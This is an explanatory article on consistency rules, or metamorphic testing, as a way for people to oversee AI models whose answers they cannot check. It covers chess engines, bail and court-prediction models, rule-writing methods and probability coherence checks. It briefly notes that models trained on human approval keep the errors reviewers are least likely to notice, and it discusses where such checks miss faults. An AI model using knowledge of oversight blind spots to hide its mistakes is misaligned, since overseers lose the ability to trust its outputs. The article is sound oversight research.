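# Who writes the consistency rules used to test AI models beyond human skill

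## What a consistency rule is and why overseers use one

A consistency rule is a statement about how the correct answers to related questions must fit together. On a road map without one-way streets, for example, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. A tester can use this rule to check a route-finding program by running it in both directions and comparing the two lengths, without knowing the correct length of any route. Software engineers have tested programs this way since 1998, and they call the method metamorphic testing and the rules metamorphic relations. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied the same method to models whose individual answers people cannot check. A person, a procedure or another AI model may write the rules.

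### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, often just a list of expected outputs. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) defines the oracle problem as the situation where no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources.

Suppose a program calculates the sine of 12 as −0.5365. A tester with no independent way to compute sines cannot tell whether that is right. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) opens with this example and gives harder ones, such as large numerical simulations and the machine code that a compiler produces, where even predicting the right output is difficult and error-prone. Similarly, a tester can easily confirm that every leg of a proposed route is a real road, but on a large map has no practical way to confirm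 that no shorter route exists. When there is no automatic oracle, meaning a way to check the output, the last source of judgement is a human who knows roughly what the program ought to do, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues).

For a model whose answers exceed human skill, that last source fails too. The main case in Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) is chess engines. No human can tell whether an engine evaluated a particular position correctly, even though anybody can see which engine won the game. Their other cases lack a usable ground truth for different reasons. The right answer to a forecast arrives only later. A prediction that a suspect will reoffend may never be tested, because a judge may jail the suspect. Sometimes people have the skill to check an answer, but doing so would take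 too much labour. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs, for each law, whether the company broke it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree (such as proving a theorem), from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks. If developers train a model on human approval for those tasks, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

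Supervising models under these conditions is called scalable oversight. Researchers have proposed several methods, such as having two models debate in front of a weaker judge. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production as of October 2026. While most of these methods aim to extract answers an overseer can trust, consistency rules have the narrower purpose of finding answers the overseer can be sure are wrong.

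### The form of a rule

Fluri and colleagues state the general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ the correct outputs, which nobody needs to know. A rule is a pair of conditions, P and Q, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

To test a model f, the overseer picks inputs x₁, …, xₙ for which P holds, collects the answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and checks whether Q holds for them. If Q fails, the inputs form a violation, and at least one answer is wrong, because Q holds for the correct answers y₁, …, yₙ.

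In software testing the original input is the source input, and the one made from it is the follow-up input. For the sine program, the source might be 12 and the follow-up π − 12, since sin(x) = sin(π − x). Rules need not be equalities, and need not pair one input with one other:

| Task | Relation between inputs (P) | Relation between correct outputs (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | Second input is π minus the first | Outputs are equal |
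| Shortest route, no one-way streets | Start and destination change places | Lengths are equal |
| Web search | Second query adds a keyword to the first | Second query returns no more results than the first |
| Matrix multiplication | A×B, A×C and A×(B+C) | The first two products add up to the third |
| Forecasting | Second question is the negation of the first | Probabilities add up to 1 |

The matrix rule, which has two source inputs and one follow-up, comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*. They also describe rules in which the tester must run the source input first, because the follow-up depends on its output. For example, a tester might search the web, notice some Australian sites among the results, and repeat the search restricted to Australian sites. The Australian sites from the first search should appear again.

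### One violation, worked through

Before a football World Cup, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Here P is the fact that Argentina cannot win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q is the condition that its probability of winning is no higher than its probability of surviving. The model's answers break Q because 50% is more than 40%.

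The violation tells the overseer that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. This holds however good the model is at forecasting in general. If the right figures are 15% for winning and 40% for the group stage, only the forecast about winning is wrong. If they are 50% and 90%, only the group-stage forecast is wrong, and if they are 15% and 90%, both are wrong.

A single violation is enough to establish a mistake, but a pass establishes much less. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always passes the negation rule, because its two answers add up to 1, even though those answers contain no information about the world. It would pass the Argentina test too, since 50% is no larger than 50%. It fails a different rule, under which the probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first times the probability of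 the second given the first. The forecaster would answer 0.5 for both events happening, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule and nine others to language models. Even a forecaster that satisfies all the laws of probability can still make badly wrong forecasts.

### False alarms and missed faults

The Argentina rule always holds because of the tournament's format, but many useful rules only usually hold. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates metamorphic testing with a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the label unchanged, as it does for "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which are both positive. But synonyms differ in tone, and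 some swaps turn a neutral sentence into a negative one. A correct program would break the rule in those cases.

A rule that correct answers can break is invalid. A false alarm is a violation in which no answer is wrong. It can come from an invalid rule or from a sound rule applied where it does not belong. The route rule is easy to misapply. On a map with one-way streets, the trip back may be longer, and a perfect program will then fail the test. The opposite error is a missed fault, a wrong answer that breaks no rule in the set. If the negation rule is the only one in use, every answer the 50% forecaster gives about a near-certain event is a missed fault.

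(The literature often uses "soundness" and "completeness" here, but not consistently. Fluri and colleagues call a check sound if every violation is a real bug. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and their word for an oracle that never rejects a correct output is "complete".)

The frequency of false alarms depends heavily on the subject, and they are very common in language tasks. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked 937 violations by hand and found that only around 60% were genuine. Most of the rest came from the method's limits when applied to natural language. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the wider experiment, which used 36 rules to run about 560,000 tests on three language models, including GPT-4, and found violations in 18%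 of tests on average. False alarms arose because a misspelling sometimes changed the meaning of a sentence, two different outputs were sometimes both acceptable, and the software that judged whether two outputs matched made errors. If the hand-checked sample is representative, about 11% of tests exposed a real mistake.

Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, accepting that they would find fewer bugs. They note that one could also use rules that have exceptions and have a human vet the extra violations. That is reasonable for the sentence-labelling program, because a human can read both sentences. For a chess engine, a human can vet only the rule and how someone applied it, because no human can check the evaluations.

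Even a rule that always holds may need some tolerance in practice. A forecasting model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next breaks the rule that the same question should get the same answer, but Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard a model for that. They measure the size of each inconsistency and count it as a failure only if it exceeds a threshold.

### Mutants and the mutation score

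People can count false alarms by inspecting the violations, though this is tedious. Missed faults are harder to count because they produce no violations to inspect. Software testers deal with this by planting faults. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the set kills.

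Two rules apply to a program that computes the average of a list of numbers. Reordering the list should leave the average unchanged, and adding 10 to every number should raise the average by 10. The table shows five mutants of the program, tested on the list 2, 4, 9, whose true average is 5. The follow-up lists are 9, 4, 2 for the first rule and 12, 14, 19 for the second.

| Mutant | Reordering rule | Add-10 rule |
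|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the first number when adding up | Broken | Broken |
| Leaves out the last number when adding up | Broken | Broken |
| Divides by one more than the length of the list | Holds | Broken |
| Subtracts each number from the total instead of adding it | Holds | Broken |
| Adds 1 to the finished average | Holds | Holds |

The reordering rule alone detects two of the five mutants, a score of 40%. Using the add-10 rule as well raises the score to 80%. Neither rule detects the last mutant, even though it is wrong on every list. A rule that doubling every number doubles the average would detect it.

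Real studies use many more mutants. Liu and colleagues generated them automatically for five Java programs, from 212 for a matrix-multiplication program to 1,905 for one that packs items into knapsacks. The score is imperfect because some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them, and small planted faults may not resemble the faults that matter. It is also harder to use for oversight. Liu and colleagues could measure missed faults because they compared each mutant with a base program whose outputs they treated as correct, and nobody has such a base version of a model that exceeds human skill. A mutation score can show that a set of rules works well on programs people understand, but applying that result to the model is an extrapolation.

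### From software testing to AI models

Segura and colleagues cite work that tested numerical programs with identities such as P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂) before the practice had a name. The general method dates from *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. They thought it wasteful that testers studied the tests a program failed but put aside the ones it passed, since a program can pass a test and still contain a fault.

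One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to search. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, the program correctly returns position 6. But an error in one line makes it skip an entry when it moves to the upper half of the list. Chen and colleagues build new tests from the successful one by asking for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7. The program finds neither. They chose these follow-up inputs with particular programming errors in mind, which took knowledge of the problem and of how programmers typically get it wrong.

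For about a decade, testers wrote most relations ad hoc, from their own experience. Li and colleagues date the first paper on generating relations systematically to 2008 and count 75 such papers by the end of 2023, 57 of them from the last five years. By then metamorphic testing had entered an international software-testing standard. It was a natural fit for AI models, because a language model often has no single correct output to compare with. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine the method with language models. In some the model is being tested, and in others it helps with the testing, for instance by proposing relations.

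Fluri and colleagues describe their work as metamorphic testing. They say earlier studies mostly used the method where the correct answer took a lot of work to obtain, while their own study applied it where the answer was beyond human knowledge.

### Proposing, validating and searching

Testing with rules involves three jobs, which different people or programs can do: proposing the rule, checking that it is valid both in general and in each application, and searching for inputs on which the model under test breaks it. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write pairs of opposite questions, then used another model call to reject pairs whose fine print meant they were not really opposites. The search can be very mechanical. In one of the chess tests of Fluri and colleagues, a genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

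Searching for violations gets cheaper as computing does because, as Terragni points out, a single relation can serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests. Validating the rules does not scale in the same way. Fluri and colleagues' definition requires conditions P and Q that humans can verify, and the method depends on this. If a model proposed a rule too intricate for any overseer to confirm, an overseer who found a violation couldn't tell whether the answers or the rule was wrong.

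## Rules written by people

Someone who cannot evaluate a chess position can still see that two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues relied on this kind of knowledge. They used four rules to test chess engines and two to test models that make legal judgements. The rules came from what people already knew about chess, chess engines and the law, and from the ordinary ability to read.

### Chess

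The engine they studied most was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. Leela searches possible continuations and gives each position a score between −1 and 1, where 1 is a win for the player to move, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The score estimates the result if both sides play perfectly. Each of the four rules describes a change to the position that should not affect the score.

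One rule concerns forced moves, where a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and can only move to one square. The player has no choice, so the positions before and after the move must have the same value. (Leela scores each position for the player whose turn it is, so the two scores should be equal and opposite.) A person needs to know only how the pieces move to write this rule and confirm that it applies.

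Another rule allows the board to be rotated or reflected. Direction matters in chess only because pawns advance one way and because castling, a joint move of king and rook, depends on the squares where those pieces began. Once the pawns and the right to castle are gone, none of the three rotations or four reflections (across the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and both diagonals) affects play. The rule-writer has to work out which rules of chess depend on direction.

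Colour mirroring applies to any position, with or without pawns. White and Black swap set-ups, which gives the same contest with the colours exchanged because both sides have the same pieces and move them in the same way.

Writing the rule about recommended moves required knowledge of chess engines as well as chess. An engine's score assumes the best play from both sides, so playing the move it recommends should leave the score unchanged. This is only approximately true, since uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimated the resulting drift at about 1/N, where N is the number of single moves left, and did not count discrepancies that small as failures.

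They tested three of the rules on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random boards for rotation and reflection, giving both sides the same four pieces. The table shows how often Leela's two scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
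| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 random, no pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 from games | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 from games | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 from games | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. Differences that large were rare, but the samples were big enough to include roughly 180 such boards in the rotation and reflection tests and 120 such positions in the recommended-move test. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which allowed White to checkmate, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

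The table does not show which rule is best at finding mistakes. Random pawnless boards differ from positions in master games, and Leela may be worse at them. Leela also had more chances to break the rotation and reflection rule, because the researchers applied seven changes to each board and recorded the largest difference.

The ranking also depends on the engine. Fluri and colleagues repeated the tests on Stockfish, another superhuman engine, with its search depth adjusted so that it scored about evenly against Leela over at least 1,000 games. Colour mirroring had produced few differences in Leela, but in the version of Stockfish that evaluates positions with a neural network, it produced differences above 0.05 in 25.0% of positions. Rotation and reflection produced the fewest small differences of the four rules (7.5%) but the most differences above 0.5 (1.8%). The raw percentages for the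 two engines are not comparable, because Stockfish scores a position as a certain win more readily than Leela does, which inflates all its differences. Still, the order of the rules changed a great deal between two engines of about equal playing strength. A rule-writer who dropped colour mirroring after seeing Leela's results would have missed most of the inconsistencies it could reveal in Stockfish.

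### Searching harder with the same rules

Leela breaks the rules less often as it plays better, but the improvement is slow. It plays better when it examines more nodes, which are steps in its search of possible continuations. The results above come from 400 nodes per position. With 3,200 nodes, eight times as many, failures of the recommended-move rule fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. The share of positions with a difference above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and no position in the sample still had a difference above 0.75.

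Random sampling becomes a poor way to find violations as they become rarer, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and measures how much Leela's score changes when it rotates each board by 180 degrees. It then selects boards with large score changes, swaps pieces between them, and makes small random changes, such as moving one piece to an adjacent square. After at most 20 generations, it starts again with new boards, until it has covered 50,000 boards.

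The ninefold gain from this search applies only to very large failures. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards (about 5), and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09% (about 45). Two further runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Random sampling found more of the small differences, with 15.0% of its boards exceeding 0.05 compared with 8.9% for the genetic algorithm, as expected when the search rewards only the size of the discrepancy.

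The search needed no new knowledge of chess and no view of Leela's internal workings.

### Law

The rules of chess determine whether two positions are equivalent, but for bail decisions Fluri and colleagues relied on the norm that a worse criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. They used the records of 1,560 real suspects, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate bias in a risk-scoring system called COMPAS. For each suspect, they created ten variants with clearly better or worse records by switching the arrest between a misdemeanour and a felony (a more serious crime) or changing the number of earlier crimes. They left the suspect's demographic details unchanged. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether each person should get bail.

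For 78 of the 1,560 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues found far more inconsistency when they tested language models on forecasting. They suggest that bail was easier because each suspect's description contained only a few features, so the model could apply a simple policy. Such a policy can be consistent but legally wrong. An earlier study similarly tested small neural networks and decision trees, which also broke the rule.

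The other legal test used a sample of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case consists of a list of facts, and a model based on legal-BERT, a language model for legal text, predicts whether the facts include a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a fact without changing its meaning should not change the prediction. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword the facts and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

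When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only if the model had been close to 50%. They then looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that one. Half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions did, so the model leaned strongly towards finding violations. An overseer who tried only random facts would have concluded that the model was very stable.

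All these results date from 2023, and current language models are much more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo. The percentages describe models of that time, but the rules do not depend on the model, so an overseer could put the same bail question to a new one.

### Comparing pairs of input categories

Fluri and colleagues wrote a few rules by thinking about each task. This approach depends on the rule-writer happening to think of the right rules, and software testers have looked for more systematic procedures. In *METRIC*, Chen, Poon and Xie introduced a procedure in which the tester goes through pairs of situations and asks the same question about each pair. They built a tool for it and found it effective and efficient in an experiment.

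Li and colleagues explain that the tester first lists the categories of the input, meaning the properties that could affect the output, and divides each category into choices that do not overlap. For a program that calculates museum ticket prices, the categories might be age group (child, adult or senior) and day (weekday or weekend). Each valid combination of one choice from every category, such as an adult on a weekday, is a complete test frame, so this example has six frames.

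The tester then takes two frames, imagines any input from each, and checks whether there is a definite relation between the correct outputs. If the museum charges more at weekends, an adult's ticket must cost more at the weekend than on a weekday, so the tester has a rule. For a child at the weekend and an adult on a weekday, the discount for children lowers the child's price but the extra charge for weekends raises it. Without knowing how large the discount and the extra charge are, the tester can't write a rule and discards the pair. The tester carries on until the pairs run out or there are enough rules.

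Six frames give 15 pairs, which is manageable, but a hundred would give 4,950. An extension called METRIC+ makes the work easier by having the tester sort the outputs into categories too, such as free entry, reduced price and full price in the museum example. If children enter free on weekdays and adults pay full price, a tool can suggest that the adult's ticket costs more, and the tester only has to confirm or refine this.

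The procedure is not tied to any particular kind of software. As Li and colleagues point out, however, people still do most of the work of choosing the categories, and a person decides whether each pair yields a rule. METRIC makes a tester less likely to overlook a pair of situations, but a tester who leaves out a category, such as school groups, will never see a pair that involves it.

### Patterns

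A tester can also start from a pattern, an abstract relation that can be turned into rules for many programs. One pattern for search engines is that a stricter search should return no more results than a looser one. This gives one rule for searches with AND and another for searches with OR. Microsoft's Live Search broke the OR rule when it returned 11,783 results for "GLIF" and none for "GLIF OR 5Y4W", although any page that matches the first search also matches the second.

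Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, recount this example and propose a much broader pattern, symmetry. Following the physicist Philip Anderson, they define it as "the existence of different viewpoints from which the system appears the same". They arrived at the pattern after noticing that two teams had independently found bugs using geometry. One team tested drones by rotating the simulated world, which should have made no difference to how they flew, and found faults that made a drone fly straight into an obstacle. The other team, at the software company Adobe, treated a series of marketing figures as a shape on a graph, moved the shape, and found three previously unknown bugs in a program that detects anomalies. Leela's rotated boards fit the same pattern.

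Symmetry alone gives a tester little idea of what to change, so Zhou and colleagues combine it with a pattern for inputs. The tester finds something in the input that has a direction and reverses it. They applied this method to several widely used systems.

| System | What the tester reverses | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 65 commercial websites | Order of prices, from low–high to high–low | The set of products, now in reverse order |
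| Google Maps navigation | Start and destination | Roughly the cost of the trip, if there are no one-way restrictions |
| Google Maps location search | The direction from one place to another | Whether one place is visible from the other |
| Face recognition in MATLAB, OpenCV and Facebook | Left and right in a photograph | Whether the software recognises the face |
| Google's video analysis service | The direction of play | The static objects that it identifies |

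None of these systems fully satisfied the rules. Some violations were software faults, but others came from users' mistaken expectations. For example, Zhou and colleagues searched Google for "American inventors" in English and then in Chinese. Thomas Edison came first in the Chinese list but was not in the top five of the English one. A user who assumed that the language of a query should not affect its results would learn that it did, which is useful even if Google's engineers never intended the lists to match.

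The table also shows that choosing a pattern still leaves much to the tester's judgement. The navigation rule needs an exception for one-way streets. The face rule works because human faces are roughly symmetrical, and it would be a bad rule for software that reads text. Reversing a video leaves a parked car in place but changes what is happening, so the video rule covers only static objects. A broad pattern suggests where to look for a rule, but someone who knows the subject has to supply these restrictions. Li and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find patterns that work across all types of software, and describe recent work that aims at a single domain instead. For example, one group used 14 patterns to derive rules for concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once.

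### Combining two rules into one

Testers can make new rules from existing ones by composition, which means applying one rule after another. This works whenever the first rule's follow-up input can serve as the second rule's source input. For the program that averages a list, combining the reordering rule with the add-10 rule gives a new rule that reordering the list and adding 10 to every number should raise the average by 10.

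Composition needs much less human judgement than the other methods. If both original rules are valid, and the second always applies to the inputs that the first produces, the composite must also be valid, and nobody has to think about averages again. For example, a quarter-turn and a reflection, applied repeatedly in different orders, generate all seven changes to a pawnless chessboard.

The main benefit is efficiency, because one test can replace two. Li and colleagues review three studies of the method, in which researchers found that a composite could often detect the faults its components together detected, and that composites were normally more efficient than using the components separately. The result depended on which rules they combined and in what order. Some pairs can be combined in only one order, and some can't be combined at all.

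A composite can also be weaker than its parts. Two rules for the sine function are:

sin(π − x) = sin(x)

sin(−x) = −sin(x)

Applying the first and then the second turns x into π − x and then into x − π, so the composite rule is

sin(x − π) = −sin(x).

Suppose a programmer confuses sine with cosine, so the program returns cos(x) for every input. It breaks the first rule, because cos(π − x) is −cos(x), and it breaks the second, because cos(−x) is cos(x). But the two sign errors cancel in the composite, which the program satisfies because cos(x − π) is −cos(x). A tester who kept only the composite would miss a fault that either original rule detects on almost any input. Later research has identified conditions under which a composite is certain to do better than its components.

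### How many rules testers need

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to how far rules can replace an oracle. Their testers were university students in computer science and software engineering with no commercial experience or previous use of metamorphic testing. The students received three hours of training but were not taught a method such as METRIC. Each then worked alone for 90 minutes to write as many relations as possible for a program. The five programs found the nearest neighbours of a data point, simplified an abstract machine called a finite automaton, packed knapsacks, multiplied matrices and chose sets to cover a collection of items.

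The students produced 99 distinct valid relations and 11 invalid ones, which the trainers removed. The students' relations immediately exposed three real bugs in published code that the researchers had meant to use as a correct reference. In the matrix program, one line set element 0 of an array where it should have set element 1. Nine of the ten students who worked on that program wrote a relation that detected this bug.

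After correcting the bugs, Liu and colleagues planted faults in the programs and compared the relations with two benchmarks. The lower benchmark was random testing without an oracle, which detects a fault only if the program crashes. The upper one was random testing with an oracle, for which they used the corrected program. Each method had up to 1,000 inputs per program. They measured where the relations fell between the two benchmarks:

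M = (faults detected by the relations − faults detected by crashes) ÷ (faults detected by the oracle − faults detected by crashes).

If crashes reveal 100 faults, the oracle 500 and the relations 460, then M is (460 − 100) ÷ (500 − 100), or 0.9. M is 0 if the relations reveal no more faults than crashes do, and 1 if they reveal as many as the oracle.

When all the relations for a program were used, M ranged from 0.96 to 1.18. It can exceed 1 because the relations create follow-up inputs that the random tests did not include. Far fewer relations were enough to bring M to 0.9. The average was three for the matrix program, four for the automaton and knapsack programs, five for the nearest-neighbour program and six for the set-covering program. A single relation was much less dependable, as only 19 of the 99 reached 0.9 alone and 55 reached at least 0.5.

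The students' results also varied. Of the 51 sets of relations, each written by one student for one program, 30 reached 0.9 and 48 reached at least 0.5. When the researchers pooled the relations of four to seven students from the same university, every pool reached at least 0.95. On average, relations from one to three students were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program.

Pooling seems to work because different people think of different things. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked four people with experience of the method to group relations they considered similar. The researchers then compared sets that took each relation from a different group with sets of the same size chosen at random. Overall, the diverse sets detected more faults, and more reliably. For the nearest-neighbour and knapsack programs, however, combining all four people's groupings did not significantly raise the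 average number of faults detected.

Liu and colleagues use an analogy with polynomials to explain why so few relations should be enough. Programmers usually write something close to what they intended, so a faulty program for computing a polynomial will probably compute some other polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree n or less agree on at most n inputs, so they differ on almost every input, and a few checks will very likely find a difference.

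The argument assumes that a fault spoils most outputs. But in Leela, even the rule that found the most large failures found them in fewer than one board in a thousand. Three to six good relations might still cover the ways an engine goes wrong, but an overseer would have to try them on a very large number of positions.

### The Hong Kong experiment

An earlier experiment gives a less favorable view of what one person can do. For *An Empirical Comparison between Direct and Indirect Test Result Checking Approaches*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2006) trained 38 postgraduate students at the University of Hong Kong for six hours. The students, mostly part-time master's students with some industry experience, tested three open-source Java programs of 231 to 281 lines. One finds a phrase in a text, one evaluates logical expressions, and one sorts the transactions in a budgeting application.

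The students tested each program with both metamorphic relations and assertions. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and that must hold at that point during a single run. Hu and colleagues then counted how many planted faults each method detected, excluding those that no test could detect.

| Program | Relations per student | Distinct relations, all students | Faults detected by relations: average student | Faults detected by relations: all students together | Faults detected by assertions: average student |
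|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 2.79 | 18 | 60% | 98% | 40% |
| Logical expressions | 5.00 | 39 | 63% | 95% | 39% |
| Transaction sorter | 2.68 | 25 | 59% | 83% | 37% |

Relations did better than assertions on every program, although the students spent more time on them. The whole class also did much better than the average student. Individual results ranged from 32% to 93%, and for the text search, the 38 students together detected nearly all the faults, while a typical student missed two in five.

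These figures are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, whose measure leaves out the faults that crashes reveal. The Hong Kong students also did much less testing, choosing their own inputs and using about 20 per program, against up to 1,000 in the other experiment. In both experiments, though, several people working separately covered much more than one person did.

Some relations detected many more faults than others. Four students wrote only one relation for the text search, that adding text at the end should not change the position of the first match. None of them detected more than 60% of the faults, however many inputs they tried. Students who used either of two other relations detected more than 80%, some with only four source inputs. One of those relations is that if everything before the first match is removed, a new search should find the phrase at the beginning.

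Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite suggests a likely reason, which is that good relations tend to make the program behave very differently on the source and follow-up inputs. When the extra text comes at the end, the program may run exactly the same steps both times and stop at the match before it reaches the addition. It would then make the same mistake twice, and the two answers would agree.

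### What the rule-writer has to know

The students in these experiments had no experience of metamorphic testing, but they already had the basic knowledge of data structures and search algorithms that the programs required. Liu and colleagues chose such programs deliberately because they considered it impractical to recruit enough testers with deep knowledge of fields such as finance or clinical systems. The trainers, too, could usually reject an invalid relation in less than a minute because they knew the programs' specifications very well. The experiments therefore show only that people can learn to write rules quickly for tasks they understand.

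Better procedures have not removed this requirement. *Metamorphic Relation Patterns for Metamorphic Testing Exploration* proposes a hierarchy of patterns but still describes finding relations as an often manual task that takes creative thinking and a good understanding of the system.

People can easily leave out a condition even when the task is familiar. Hu and colleagues list all 18 relations that their students wrote for the text search, and at least three are invalid as printed. One of these drops the last letter of the search phrase and requires the shorter phrase to appear no later in the text than the full phrase. This can fail when the full phrase is not in the text, because the program then returns −1. For example, searching "cat" for "cab" correctly gives −1, but searching for "ca" correctly gives 0, the first position. Since 0 is greater than −1, a correct program violates the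 relation. Anyone who can read the example can repair the relation by requiring that the full phrase occur in the text.

The four chess rules avoid this problem by staying close to the rulebook and to the definition of an engine's score. Chess players know much more about what makes a position good, but most of it has exceptions. For instance, an extra queen nearly always improves a player's chances, but occasionally it causes stalemate, an immediate draw in which the opponent is not in check but has no legal move. In that case, a lower score from the engine would be correct. People know about stalemate, so they can exclude it from a rule. If a model were better at a subject than any person, its human overseers might not know which exceptions to exclude.

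## Rules derived from probability theory

The laws of probability have no exceptions and apply to every subject, so people can write consistency rules from them without expertise in the subject being tested. Someone who knows nothing about virology can still be certain that an outbreak in 2027 is no more likely than an outbreak in 2027 or 2028, because the second event includes the first.

### The Dutch book argument

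The traditional argument for these laws treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices for bets. A bet on an event pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and the forecaster agrees to buy or sell it at the stated probability. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives a probability of 0.5 that Donald Trump will win the presidency and 0.7 that someone else will. An opponent can sell the model both bets for 1.2 and pay out exactly 1 whoever wins, a certain gain of 0.2. If the prices added up to less than 1, the opponent would buy both bets instead.

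A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and probabilities that allow one are called incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that, for a finite set of events, a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities break a law of probability.

Nobody has to list the rules, because a computer that is given some events and the logical relations between them can check every law at once by searching for a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar list all the outcomes that the events can distinguish and record which events happen in each. They then use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the bets for or against each event that maximise the profit in the worst outcome, with stakes that total at most 1. If that maximum is zero, the forecasts are coherent.

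In one case, a model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833. Betting a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

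Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only to measure incoherence, since a language model that never bets loses no money. An overseer can tell that an incoherent set of probabilities contains at least one wrong number without the betting argument, because the true probabilities are coherent.

Accuracy is another reason to require coherent forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their combined score in every possible outcome. For example, forecasts of 0.5 that Trump wins and 0.7 that he loses would move to 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the total squared error from 0.74 to 0.72 if he wins and from 0.34 to 0.32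 if he loses.

Coherent forecasts can still be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Ten checks

The number of outcomes can grow very quickly with the number of events. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Paleka and colleagues instead use ten small rules, each involving only two to four questions. In the table, F(P) is the forecaster's probability for P.

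| Rule | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q mean the same) | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
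| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

The expected-evidence rule is probably the least familiar. In one example, P is the space industry earning over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning the US House of Representatives in 2026, and gives P a 30% chance if they win and a 10% chance if they don't. The forecaster's overall probability for P must then be 20%.

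### The arbitrage measure

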